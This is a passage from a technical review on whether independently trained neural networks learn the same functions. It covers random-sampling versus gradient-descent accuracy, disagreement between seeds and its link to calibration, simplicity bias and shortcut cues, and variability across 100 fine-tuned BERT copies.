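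To save time, Pakman and colleagues ran several walks that covered different, overlapping ranges of accuracies and sometimes exchanged settings. The longest calculation still took 645 hours, with nearly a billion steps per walk. The estimated volume fell so steeply on either side of its peak that a random fit would almost always have an accuracy close to the one at the peak, so they used that accuracy as the score for random sampling.

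### A gap that narrows but stays open

For comparison, Pakman and colleagues trained the same networks with gradients. A binary weight cannot change by a small amount, so the training method keeps a decimal number for each weight, adjusts that number, and uses only its sign when the network computes an answer. They used the Adam optimiser both with the full training set at every step ("full-batch") and with small random batches ("SGD").

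With 30 MNIST images, the base network scored 28.5% under random sampling and 58.7% under full-batch training. With 300 images the scores were 66.6% and 83.2%, and with 600 they were 75.0% and 88.5%. The table shows gradient training's lead over random sampling for each network, in percentage points.

| Data and network | Full-batch lead at 30, 300 and 600 images | SGD lead at 30, 300 and 600 images |
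|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2, 16.6, 13.5 | 27.4, 11.7, 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7, 8.3, 12.6 | 16.7, 6.5, 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6, 15.4, 11.9 | 27.1, 14.9, 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1, 14.4, 9.1 | 24.6, 7.3, 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2, 11.3, 5.4 | 17.5, 6.1, 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8, 15.5, 11.5 | 25.6, 14.9, 11.7 |

All twelve of gradient training's leads shrank as the number of images rose from 30 to 300. Four grew between 300 and 600 images: both leads for the deeper network on MNIST, and the SGD leads for the base and deeper networks on Fashion-MNIST. Three of these increases were about one point or less, well within the variation between training runs, which was often around five points. The results show a trend towards the volume hypothesis, but gradient training was ahead in every comparison, so the hypothesis didn't hold in any of them.

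The trend also looks weaker when one compares error counts, since a gap in percentage points tends to close as both methods approach 100% accuracy. On MNIST, the base network made 1.7 times as many errors under random sampling as under full-batch training with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. But on Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

Pakman and colleagues propose that this dependence on data reconciles the two earlier studies, since Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images and Yang and colleagues used more. This probably explains part of the difference, but in the MNIST example from Yang and colleagues, typical settings beat SGD with only 250 images, fewer than the 300 at which gradient training led by 6.1 points or more in the binary networks. The network in the MNIST example was much smaller, with about 1.5 weights per image, while the base binary network had 250 parameters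 per image even with 300 images. The ratio of images to weights may therefore matter more than the number of images alone, though the two studies also differ in the kind of weights and the training method.

Pakman and colleagues also found that the peaks became sharper with more data for all six combinations of network and dataset, meaning that random fits became more alike in accuracy. They took this as a sign that the volume was concentrating on a smaller set of functions, which would make separate draws more likely to agree. However, they measured only how many images each network got right, not which ones.

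### Why simple targets have large volumes

Berchenko (2024) argued in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* that randomly sampled functions that fit the training data generalise because random construction favours simple functions. The main theorem concerns logical formulas built as trees of AND and OR gates, not neural networks. The learner builds a random tree, checks it against the data, and repeats until a tree fits, as in Guess and Check.

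The proof compares the probability of drawing the true rule with the probability of drawing a bad rule that fits the data. If the true rule on n input bits needs L gates, a random tree computes it with probability at least (1/4) × (8n)^−L, so the learner finds it within about 4 × (8n)^L attempts on average. For images of 784 black or white pixels and a true rule with ten gates, that is at most about 4 × 10^38 attempts. A rule that agrees with the true one on no more than 60% of images fits 200 random examples with a probability of at most 0.6^200, or about 4 × 10^−45. Multiplying the two numbers gives a chance of roughly two in a million that the learner finds such a rule before the true one. With 100 examples the product is far above 1, so the argument gives no guarantee.

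In effect the learner chooses among only the candidates it has time to try, and a simple target keeps their number small. The same reasoning applies to any network whose prior over functions favours simple ones. Pakman and colleagues therefore treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. They add that the hypothesis is a poor starting point for an explanation, because whether a weight setting "generalises well" depends on later data, whereas the prior exists before there is any data. If the training labels are random, for example, no fit generalises, however large its volume.

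This argument removes one apparent source of support for convergence, because the evidence that good solutions have large volumes is not independent of the evidence that random networks compute simple functions.

Berchenko draws a stronger conclusion, that the optimiser influences which function a network learns but is not the main cause of simplicity bias. The theorem shows that a learner can generalise without an optimiser, but it doesn't rule out that gradient descent adds something, and Berchenko's later experiments with Pakman and Kreimer found that it clearly does. Berchenko also says that infinitely wide networks reach the same distribution of functions by gradient descent as by random sampling, but when Mingard and colleagues calculated both distributions for the same task, the two differed noticeably.

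### The volume around a trained language model

None of these methods can count random fits for a language model. Scherlis and Belrose instead estimated the volume of the region around one trained network in which its behaviour barely changes. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they included networks whose average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the trained model was below 0.01 nats. They estimate that random starting weights have a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of falling in this region, an average factor of nearly 10^12 per weight.

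To get this number, Scherlis and Belrose moved away from the trained weights in random directions and measured how far they could go before reaching the boundary. Volume depends on distance raised to the power of the number of weights, so with 31 million weights, a direction that allows 1% more movement counts about 10^134,000 times as much. A random sample nearly always misses the directions that matter most. They reduced this problem by favouring directions in which the loss appeared flat, based on Adam's records. This greatly raised the estimates, but they say it is still unclear how close the estimates are to the true value.

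Comparisons between networks are more informative than the absolute figure. One image classifier was trained normally on CIFAR-10, and another was "poisoned" by rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images while it learned the training set. By the end of training, the region around the poisoned network was smaller than the region around the normal one, which fits the idea that functions that generalise badly are more complex and have less volume. Until about 30,000 steps, the poisoned network's region was larger, because that network had at first learned less. The volume tended to shrink during training in both the classifiers and the language model.

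Scherlis and Belrose doubt that gradient descent samples exactly at random, because it moves faster along steep directions than shallow ones. They find a weaker version plausible, in which the chance of a run ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's total volume, while the optimiser determines where in the region the run stops. If all the weights in a region give similar behaviour, this weaker version would be enough to predict how often separate runs behave alike.

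However, their measurements cannot confirm it. The volume around one trained network leaves out distant weight settings that compute the same function, such as those produced by swapping neurons. It also doesn't measure how often training reaches that region. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the volume of starting weights that lead to a given behaviour after training, which would be close to the probability of that outcome under SGD.

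### The same accuracy without the same function

A network can generalise well above chance without gradient descent, but gradient descent often finds better solutions than random sampling when networks are large and data are scarce. It is still unclear whether this difference vanishes for large networks with plentiful data. The close match between P_SGD and P_B on 10,000 digits suggests that the difference may become small, but that match depends on the infinite-width calculation.

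Most of the direct comparisons measured accuracy, which does not show whether two methods find the same functions. Even if random sampling and gradient descent had been equally accurate in every comparison in the table, they could still have produced networks that make different mistakes.

Networks that give the same answers can still respond differently to further training. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that learned modular arithmetic through sampling by volume with networks that learned it through AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights. Both kinds generalised perfectly. After further training to memorise noisy new data, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks dropped to about 75%. The sampled networks' weight matrices had higher effective rank both before and after the noisy training, so by this measure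 they were more complex.

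## How often do separately trained image classifiers disagree?

Two image classifiers that differ only in their seeds usually have almost the same accuracy, but they label a noticeable share of ordinary test images differently. Engineers call this disagreement churn. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) describes it as the region between the two networks' decision boundaries, where their labels differ. For standard networks trained on CIFAR-10, about one test image in twenty falls in that region. This share depends little on how different the two runs were at the start, and it is close to each network's error rate.

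### One weight is enough

Jordan (2023) examined three random choices that could make training runs differ: the starting weights, the order of the training images, and data augmentation, which randomly flips and shifts the images. This work appeared in *Calibrated Chaos*, the first version of the study that trained a network 60,000 times. Jordan gave each choice its own seed in order to vary one while keeping the other two fixed. With all three fixed, training produced the same network every time.

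Fixing two of the three sources of randomness, so that only the starting weights varied, made runs more alike in short training but had almost no effect in long training. After four epochs, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points when all three sources varied and 0.38 when only the starting weights did. After 64 epochs, the figures were 0.160 and 0.158. If each source added its own share of variation, fixing two of them should have made runs more alike after long training too.

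Jordan then made a much smaller change, multiplying one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 before training and keeping everything else the same. Larger changes to all of a trained network's weights at once usually don't reduce its accuracy. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks with different seeds. Changing only the first batch of images, or the numerical precision of the first training step, had a similar effect. In short training runs, changing the single weight had somewhat less effect than changing the seed, with disagreement of 7.0% to 7.5% compared with about 8.5%.

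The later in training Jordan altered the weight, the less the two networks disagreed at the end. *The Butterfly Effect* (Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues, 2025) describes an early "chaotic" phase in which even extremely small changes reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and reports that this sensitivity fades rapidly as training continues.

These results help resolve a conflict between earlier findings on whether the starting weights or the order of the data causes more disagreement between runs. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) found that all sources of randomness had similar effects and traced this to the instability of training. Jordan confirmed this result, but only for long training.

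So two runs that start from nearly the same weights can still classify doubtful images differently. This instability makes the networks disagree on only about 5% of the test images, and a theory of convergence has to explain why they agree on the other 95%.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Among the 60,000 runs of 64 epochs, the most accurate run scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the least accurate. To test whether the high-scoring runs were really better, Jordan split the 10,000 test photographs into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other, and the single best run on the first half was not above average on the second.

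A run can score well on a test set because it happens to classify more of the doubtful photographs correctly, without being any better on the underlying distribution, the unlimited supply of similar photographs from which the test set comes. To estimate how much accuracy on that distribution varies between runs, Jordan took the variance of test accuracy (standard deviation 0.149 points) and subtracted the variance that independent errors would produce (standard deviation 0.145 points). The difference is about 0.0012, which gives a standard deviation of only about 0.034 points. Real differences in quality therefore account for only about a twentieth of the variance in test accuracy.

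The pattern also held on ImageNet. Jordan trained a thousand copies of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with residual connections, and their accuracy averaged 71.0%. The standard deviation across copies was 0.118 points on the test set and an estimated 0.034 points on the underlying distribution.

The original subtitle of Jordan's study called this variation "harmless and inevitable". It is harmless in the sense that an engineer who trains once gets a network about as accurate as one trained from any other seed. But the seed can still change the answer for a particular image, which matters to someone who depends on that answer. Jordan adds that runs differ more on unfamiliar kinds of images.

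### Why disagreement is close to error

If two networks each mislabel a share ε of the test images, their disagreement rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2ε. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, proposed that it is usually close to ε. Their conjecture applies to two classifiers of the same type that each fit their own training set perfectly, with both sets drawn from the same distribution. Kernel machines and decision trees behaved the same way as neural networks.

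Nakkiran and Bansal proved the conjecture for a very simple method, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training image. With plenty of data, the two classifiers copy the labels of two different training images that both closely resemble the new one. The new image's true label is in effect a third random draw from the labels of images like it. The two copied labels therefore differ from each other about as often as either differs from the true one.

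Nakkiran and Bansal trained a network to distinguish animals from objects after relabelling 30% of the cats in the training set as objects. The network fitted the training labels and then classified roughly 30% of the cats in the test set as objects, while its predictions for other animals hardly changed. A network with an overriding bias towards simple rules might have memorised the wrong labels as exceptions and classified nearly every new cat as an animal.

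The nearest-neighbour argument fails when both classifiers have the same training set, because they then always copy the same label. But Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that sharing a training set does not greatly reduce disagreement between neural networks. Each row of the table is an average over 100 ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

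| What differed between the runs | Test error | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Training on the same images, rather than different images of the same kind, lowered disagreement by only four or five percentage points. Sharing the starting weights made no clear difference. Results were similar for many variants of the network and for two other image datasets. When runs shared their training data, the test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. This relationship roughly held even for networks that trained on only 2,000 images and misclassified more than half of the test set.

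Jiang and colleagues explained the equality through calibration. When many runs vote on the label of each image, the votes are calibrated if they match the true frequencies. For example, among images that 30% of the runs label "cat", 30% are cats.

Now take a task with two classes, and all the images for which a share q of the runs votes for class 1. Two randomly chosen runs disagree on such an image if one votes for class 1 and the other for class 2, which has probability

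q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

If the votes are calibrated, a share q of these images belongs to class 1, and a run mislabels each of them with probability 1 − q. The remaining share, 1 − q, belongs to class 2, and a run mislabels each of those with probability q. The average error is therefore also q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). This holds for every q, so the expected disagreement over the whole test set equals the expected error. The proof for more than two classes follows the same steps.

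For example, suppose that 70% of the runs vote for class 1 on each of 100 images. If the votes are calibrated, 70 images belong to class 1, and each run gets about 21 of them wrong. The other 30 belong to class 2, and each run again gets about 21 wrong. Each run therefore gets about 42% of the images wrong, and two runs also disagree on about 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of them.

The equality applies to averages, not to single images. If every run mislabels an image the same way, the error on that image is 100% and the disagreement is zero. Other images have more disagreement than error, and calibration makes these differences cancel out in the average.

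In a two-class task, the variance of a run's answer to one image is q(1 − q), exactly half the disagreement on that image. If the votes are calibrated and all runs are equally good, the variance of accuracy on a test set of n images should therefore be ε/(2n). Jordan tested this prediction by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in all 511 possible ways and training networks on each task. The formula predicted the variance with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit.

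### How much of the agreement is left to explain

Networks that make errors must sometimes disagree if their votes are calibrated. If every run gave the same answers, every vote would be unanimous, and calibrated unanimous votes are always right. Jordan called variation between runs inevitable in this sense.

If two runs disagree as often as each one errs, that also determines how many mistakes they share. In a two-class task, two runs disagree on an image when exactly one of them is wrong. If each run has error rate ε and both are wrong on a share b of the images, they disagree on 2(ε − b). Setting this equal to ε gives b = ε/2, so each run shares half of its mistakes with the other. With more than two classes, the runs share at least half, because both can be wrong and still give different labels. Jordan's 64-epoch runs fit this. They mislabelled an average of 5.58% of the photographs,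 and exactly one of two runs was right on about 4.2%, so a run shared about 62% of its mistakes with another.

This overlap is far more than independent errors would give, since two unrelated classifiers with 5% error would share only 5% of their mistakes, but far less than if both runs had found the same function. For two-class tasks, the error consistency score, which removes the agreement due to accuracy alone, is 1 − 1/(2(1 − ε)). The score is about 0.38 at 20% error and 0.47 at 5%, and it stays below 0.5 even as calibrated networks improve and their raw agreement approaches 100%.

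The equality also means that if a better training recipe cuts the error from 10% to 5% and the votes stay calibrated, disagreement also falls from 10% to 5%, whether the improvement came from more data, a better architecture or a stronger preference for simple functions. Rising agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence for simplicity bias unless it exceeds what the gain in accuracy alone would produce.

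### When calibration fails

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, criticised the explanation by Jiang and colleagues on several grounds. They showed that the proof does not depend on separate training runs. It applies to any classifier that outputs probabilities, because the "disagreement rate" is the error rate the classifier would have if its probabilities were correct. On this view, assuming calibration is almost the same as assuming that the disagreement rate equals the error rate.

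They also trained 25 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and tested their calibration on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. On both datasets, calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was markedly worse on CINIC-10. Checking calibration on new images requires their labels, which are enough to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this circularity.

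The criticism weakens the calibration explanation more than the observed link between disagreement and test error. In the same experiments, test error rose almost linearly with disagreement, even where calibration was poor. Kirsch and Gal conclude that the proposed calibration measures do not explain this regularity. Jiang and colleagues also found a closer match than calibration error alone would guarantee. For runs that differed only in their starting weights, the calibration error allowed a gap of up to 9.8 percentage points between test error and disagreement, but the actual gap was 3.0.

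Some classifiers agree across training runs without being accurate. A linear classifier with a penalty on large weights has only one best setting of its weights, so repeated training produces nearly the same function whatever the seed. When Jordan trained such a classifier on CIFAR-10 many times, its accuracy had a standard deviation below 0.01 points. The runs make nearly the same predictions even when they are wrong, so their votes cannot be calibrated. A strong enough preference for a single simplest function would have made neural networks behave this way too.

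### Why voting still helps

Equally accurate recipes can also differ in how much their runs vary. Jordan tested two weakened versions of the standard CIFAR-10 recipe, one with 80% of the training images removed and one without data augmentation. Both averaged about 87.5% accuracy, but the variance in accuracy between runs was 3.5 times as large in the version without augmentation.

Jordan also pooled the predictions of many networks into an ensemble, which reached 91.2% accuracy without augmentation and 89.8% with the smaller training set. Pooling can't correct a mistake that most of the networks make, but it can correct less common ones. If 60% of runs label a photograph correctly, a single run has a 40% chance of getting it wrong, but a vote among many runs will almost certainly get it right. The larger gain without augmentation therefore suggests that those runs shared fewer of their mistakes,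 even though each run made about as many. Jordan concludes that augmentation reduces variation between runs, but does not know how.

Variation between runs also depends on the learning rate. Of the rates Jordan tried, 0.5 gave both the highest average accuracy and the lowest variance. Doubling it raised the standard deviation of test-set accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance in real quality rose fivefold. So when the learning rate is too high, some seeds really produce better networks than others.

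### Comparing decision boundaries

A test set samples a classifier's function only at isolated points. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) compared two networks in the space between those points. They picked three CIFAR-10 images at random and recorded the labels that both networks gave to 2,500 points on the plane through all three, where each point is a mixture of the images. They repeated this for 500 sets of three images and calculated the share of points on which the networks agreed.

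The table shows this share for runs that used SGD, with and without sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which steers training towards flat solutions. VGG is an older convolutional network without residual connections. ViT is a transformer that treats image patches somewhat like words, and MLP-Mixer processes patches without convolution or attention.

| Network | Test accuracy, SGD | Agreement on planes, SGD | Test accuracy, SGD with SAM | Agreement on planes, SGD with SAM |
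|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.30% | 83.74% | 95.68% | 87.22% |
| VGG | 93.13% | 80.92% | 93.90% | 84.21% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.04% | 66.51% | 82.18% | 68.06% |
| ViT | 75.49% | 75.13% | 74.72% | 75.19% |

Two ResNet-18 runs disagreed on about 16% of the points, more than three times their error rate on test images. The points are mostly blends of images with no correct label, so training does less to make the networks agree on them. Accuracy doesn't explain all the differences in the table. ViT was less accurate than MLP-Mixer, but its runs agreed with each other considerably more.

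SAM favors flat solutions, and its results provide some evidence that such a preference can increase agreement by itself. It reduced ResNet-18's test error by about 8% but its disagreement on the planes by about 21%. For VGG, the reductions were about 11% and 17%. The weights of flat solutions take fewer bits to describe, so we would expect these results if simplicity made runs more alike. However, ViT's agreement barely changed, so the effect is not general.

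Decision boundaries varied with architecture. In a plane through images of an aeroplane, a frog and a bird, ViT and MLP-Mixer consistently labelled one area "automobile", while the convolutional networks did not. Convolutional networks of different designs had similar decision regions, with or without residual connections. Somepalli and colleagues remark that ResNet-18 and ViT make similar predictions on test data despite their very different boundaries. However, they report accuracies of 95.3% and 75.5% for the two networks, which must therefore disagree on at least 19.8% of test images.

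### The effect of width

Somepalli and colleagues also varied the width of ResNet-18 from 1 to 64, where 64 is the standard size. They trained one set of networks on correct labels and another with 20% of the labels replaced by wrong ones, using the same wrong labels in every run. With the wrong labels, test error fell as the networks grew to width 4, rose to a peak at width 10, and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, where a network has just enough capacity to fit its training data.

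Runs agreed well when the networks were very narrow or very wide, but agreement dropped steeply near the threshold. Somepalli and colleagues counted the separate regions in each plane. The count rose sharply around width 10, where the planes broke up into many small patches that changed from seed to seed. With correct labels the effect was milder. The number of regions peaked at about width 7, and agreement dipped slightly.

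Much wider networks fit nearly all the wrong labels with far fewer patches, so fitting those labels does not require so many. At width 10, a wrongly labelled image lay just inside the boundary of a region with its assigned label, while at width 64 it lay in the middle of a smooth region. Beyond the threshold, the typical distance from an image to the nearest boundary grew with width, even for wrongly labelled images. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that most of the extra error near the threshold comes from unstable boundaries that are not needed to fit the data.

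Beyond the threshold, wider networks learn simpler boundaries and separate runs learn more similar ones, which is some of the better evidence that simplicity and agreement go together. Test error falls over the same range, so higher accuracy could explain part of the growing agreement. Accuracy does not as easily explain why separate runs of very narrow networks agree well, since these networks cannot fit the training data. They can represent few functions, so limited capacity may lead their runs to agree, as simplicity bias does for wide networks.

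### Different models instead of different seeds

More recent work on image models often compares different models instead of repeated runs of one training recipe. This work studies predictive multiplicity, where models perform about equally well but contradict each other on individual cases. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) uses eight classifiers from three architecture families and divides their disagreement into within-family and between-family parts. If the between-family part is larger, architecture is the main source of disagreement. Models in the same family differ in size or version, so the within-family part measures more than the effect of the random seed.

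*Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) compares three large image models, CLIP, DINOv2 and ViT-21K. For each of 10,000 test images, it finds the 50 training images that each model represents as most similar, and measures how far CLIP's list overlaps with the other two. It also fits a linear classifier to each model's representations. All three classifiers were right on 68.3% of the images whose lists overlapped by at least 40%, but on only 24.1% of those whose lists overlapped by less than 10%. Models with different architectures and training methods therefore tend to agree more about which training images resemble a test image when they all classify it correctly. This is again what one would expect if some images are easier than others.

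## Do runs that agree on test data agree on unfamiliar inputs?

Several different rules can often fit the same training data and disagree only on kinds of input that the data don't include, as in the earlier example of telling swans from bears by colour or by shape. Two runs that give the same answers on test data may therefore have learned different rules.

In some experiments, all runs rely on the same simple cue, so they agree on unfamiliar inputs even when they are all wrong. In others, runs with nearly identical test scores give very different answers on unfamiliar inputs.

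### When all runs use the same cue

Shah and colleagues built datasets in which one simple cue and many complex ones each predict the label perfectly. In one dataset, each input has 50 coordinates. The first is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one threshold separates the classes. In each of the other 49, the classes alternate across five bands of values, so a rule based on one of these coordinates needs four thresholds.

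Shuffling a coordinate's values among the test inputs breaks its link to the label, so a drop in the network's score shows that the network relied on that coordinate. The score measures how well the network's outputs rank one class above the other, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling the simple coordinate cut the score to 0.50. Shuffling all 49 complex coordinates left it at 1.00, and so did shuffling 249 of them in a larger version. The networks were still able to learn from the complex coordinates, because they reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples when the simple coordinate was removed.

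The result was the same for images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with cars, and the other paired the digit 1 with trucks. Four standard image classifiers, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, relied only on the digit, and shuffling the photographs left their outputs essentially unchanged. GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

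Networks like these should agree with each other far more often than their accuracy would suggest. On ordinary test images, the disagreement rate is usually close to the error rate. Suppose a new test set pairs zeros with trucks, and the photograph determines the correct label. Networks that use only the digit would get every image wrong, but their disagreement rate would be close to zero. This is an inference from Shah and colleagues' results, because they measured which cue each network used and not how often pairs of networks agreed.

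One study found that networks of different designs shared a weakness. For each network, the researchers searched for a single small change that would make it fail when added to any input. More than 99% of the change was to the simple cue, and essentially the same change worked against fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks.

The networks relied on the simple coordinate even when it was less reliable than the complex ones. In another dataset, the simple coordinate carried no information for 10% of the inputs, so a rule based on it could be at most 95% accurate, while each complex coordinate still predicted the label perfectly. The networks used only the simple coordinate and labelled about 95% of test inputs correctly. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had apparently memorised many of the ambiguous examples instead of learning to use a complex coordinate.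 An extensive search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not change this.

Shah and colleagues pooled the predictions of independently trained networks. This improved the results somewhat, but the pooled classifier still used none of the complex cues, because pooling can't recover a cue that none of the runs has learned.

### Making runs differ on purpose

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues extended the experiment to images made of four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph. Any one block was enough to predict the label. They trained 32 ordinary networks and repeated this five times. Every network used only the digit, and none did better than chance when the digit no longer matched the label.

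They then trained 32 networks together and penalised them for being alike. The penalty depends on each network's input gradient, which lists how much its top score changes when each part of the input changes slightly. To compare two networks, they multiplied the gradients entry by entry and added up the results. If an input has two cues and both networks respond only to the first, their gradients might both be (1, 0), and the sum is 1. If the second network instead responds only to the other cue, its gradient might be (0, 1), and the sum is 0. Training minimised the usual errors plus a multiple of these sums over all pairs of networks.

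Every network still had to fit the training labels, so using different cues was a good way to reduce the penalty. Pushing the networks' weights apart would not have had the same effect, because networks with very different weights can compute the same function. With the penalty, some networks learned cues that ordinary training had always missed. So the ordinary runs were alike even though the same architecture could fit the data in other ways.

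This method produces several rules but doesn't identify the right one. If every bird in the training photographs appears against a blue sky, for example, the data give no reason to prefer a rule based on the bird's shape over one based on the background. Teney and colleagues therefore leave the choice to a separate step that uses other information, such as a few labelled photographs of birds in other settings.

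### How the amount of data changes the cue

The preferred cue can change as the training set grows. In the earlier example of Marty and colleagues' description-length account, a learner switched from a colour rule (100 bits, plus 0.3 per label) to a shape rule (1,100 bits, plus 0.1 per label) at 5,000 examples, when the bits saved on labels equalled the extra length of the shape rule. A third possible rule takes 11,100 bits because it requires memorising many small watermarks in the images, but it adds no bits per label. The table gives the total for each rule in bits.

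| Training examples | Colour rule | Shape rule | Watermark rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **400** | 1,200 | 11,100 |
| 20,000 | 6,100 | **3,100** | 11,100 |
| 200,000 | 60,100 | 21,100 | **11,100** |

The learner switches from shape to watermarks at 100,000 examples. If only the shape rule works on images from a new source, the learner does best on them with an intermediate amount of data. With less data it uses the colour shortcut, and with more it uses the watermark rule, which is more complex and also fails on the new images.

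Marty and colleagues tested these predictions by training networks to tell whether the digit in an image was below or above 5. The images came from several artificial sources, each with its own link between colour and label and its own set of watermarks. To estimate how many bits it takes to learn each rule, they trained networks on data in which only one cue predicted the label, and added up the extra bits the networks' predictions used before they had learned the rule. From these estimates, they calculated how much data it should take for networks to switch from one cue to another. They then trained networks on different amounts of data and looked for the point at which shuffling the new cue hurt performance more than shuffling the old one.

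The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Making the colour less reliable made the first switch happen earlier, and adding watermarks that the networks could memorise delayed the second. Near a switch, though, the networks used both cues and changed over gradually, whereas the ideal learner changes all at once.

The method measures a rule's difficulty by how much data networks need to learn it. The account therefore predicts how cues compete from how easily a network learns each one separately, but it doesn't explain why one cue is easier to learn than another.

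This result also seems to conflict with the networks that kept using a cue with 95% accuracy when perfect cues were available, but the two are compatible if Shah and colleagues' training set was large enough to learn a complex rule when nothing else worked, but too small to favor that rule over the simpler cue. The unreliable cue wastes 0.1 bits per label, since one label in ten is a coin toss, so with enough data the bits saved by a perfect cue should outweigh the complexity of its rule.

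### Different architectures, different cues

Ease of learning also depends on the architecture. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares plain fully connected networks with small transformers on parity cues. Each cue is a string of bits. About half of the bits matter, and the label depends on whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. The network has to discover which bits matter. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 bits of 16 and 705,432 ways to choose 11 of 22, so longer cues are much harder. Paren could also make a cue less reliable by reversing some labels.

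The transformers did better than the fully connected networks with unreliable labels but worse with long cues. With 80,000 examples and a fixed number of training steps, the fully connected networks learned a reliable 22-bit cue. The transformers did best with 8,000 examples, learning cues of up to 16 bits. With 80,000 examples, they could not fit even the training labels for an 18-bit cue, because the more varied data slowed their training. They learned that cue when Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data.

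In another experiment, five short cues were each right 60% of the time and a sixth cue was always right. If the short cues err independently, a majority vote among them is right about 68% of the time, which gives the networks a shortcut. With 8,000 examples, neither the fully connected networks nor the transformers could use the perfect cue once it had 14 bits, and in most conditions both already failed at 10. With unlimited new examples, the fully connected networks improved in every condition, while the transformers often got worse.

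The same dataset can lead different architectures to use different cues, while runs of one architecture favor the same ones. The comparison is limited because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used a different learning rate and different safeguards against overfitting. Paren also reports averages over at least five seeds, which do not show whether individual runs used different cues. With only two competing cues and at least 80,000 examples, both kinds of network learned to use the better cue.

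### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found runs that matched closely on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones. They took 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google had already trained on a large amount of text, and fine-tuned (further trained) each one to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

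On new examples of the same kind, every copy of BERT scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. Each copy was wrong on about 16% of the examples, but two copies differed on only 6.9%, so they shared at least 78% of their mistakes. Separately trained CIFAR-10 classifiers shared roughly 62%. The copies of BERT may have overlapped more because they started with nearly all their weights in common.

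McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from any other sentence that contains all of its words. This gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. The best and worst copies must therefore have disagreed on at least 66% of the pairs.

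Chance differences on individual sentences cannot produce such a wide range. If each copy's errors were independent and all copies were equally good, the standard deviation would be about 4 percentage points even on a test of only 100 pairs, but it was 17. By contrast, on ordinary test photographs, errors are nearly independent and no run is much better than another. A later paper, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), describes two groups among the 100 copies that lie in separate low-error regions of weight space, one that used syntax with some success and one that treated sentences almost as unordered collections of words.

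The copies had reasonably similar scores in five of the test's six main categories. When the shortcut gave the right answer, nearly every copy was right. When the first sentence was passive, as in "The student was stopped by the doctor", and the second was "The student stopped the doctor", no copy scored above 4%. So all the copies used the shortcut on passives, but only some used it consistently on swapped subjects and objects.

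McCoy and colleagues suggest that when a learner's biases are too weak to favor one of many solutions, small accidents of training determine which one it reaches. They note that children hear very different sentences but end up with similar grammars, and propose that stronger built-in biases would make separate runs more alike. The experiments with digits and photographs support this proposal, but also show that a strong bias can lead every run to the same shortcut.

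### Underspecified training

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different functions that perform about equally well on data like the training data. They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which using a bad rule improves performance on the training data. For example, doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, so a classifier does better on such images if it looks for the ink. A structural failure should produce the same defect in every run, while an underspecified procedure may produce it in only some runs.

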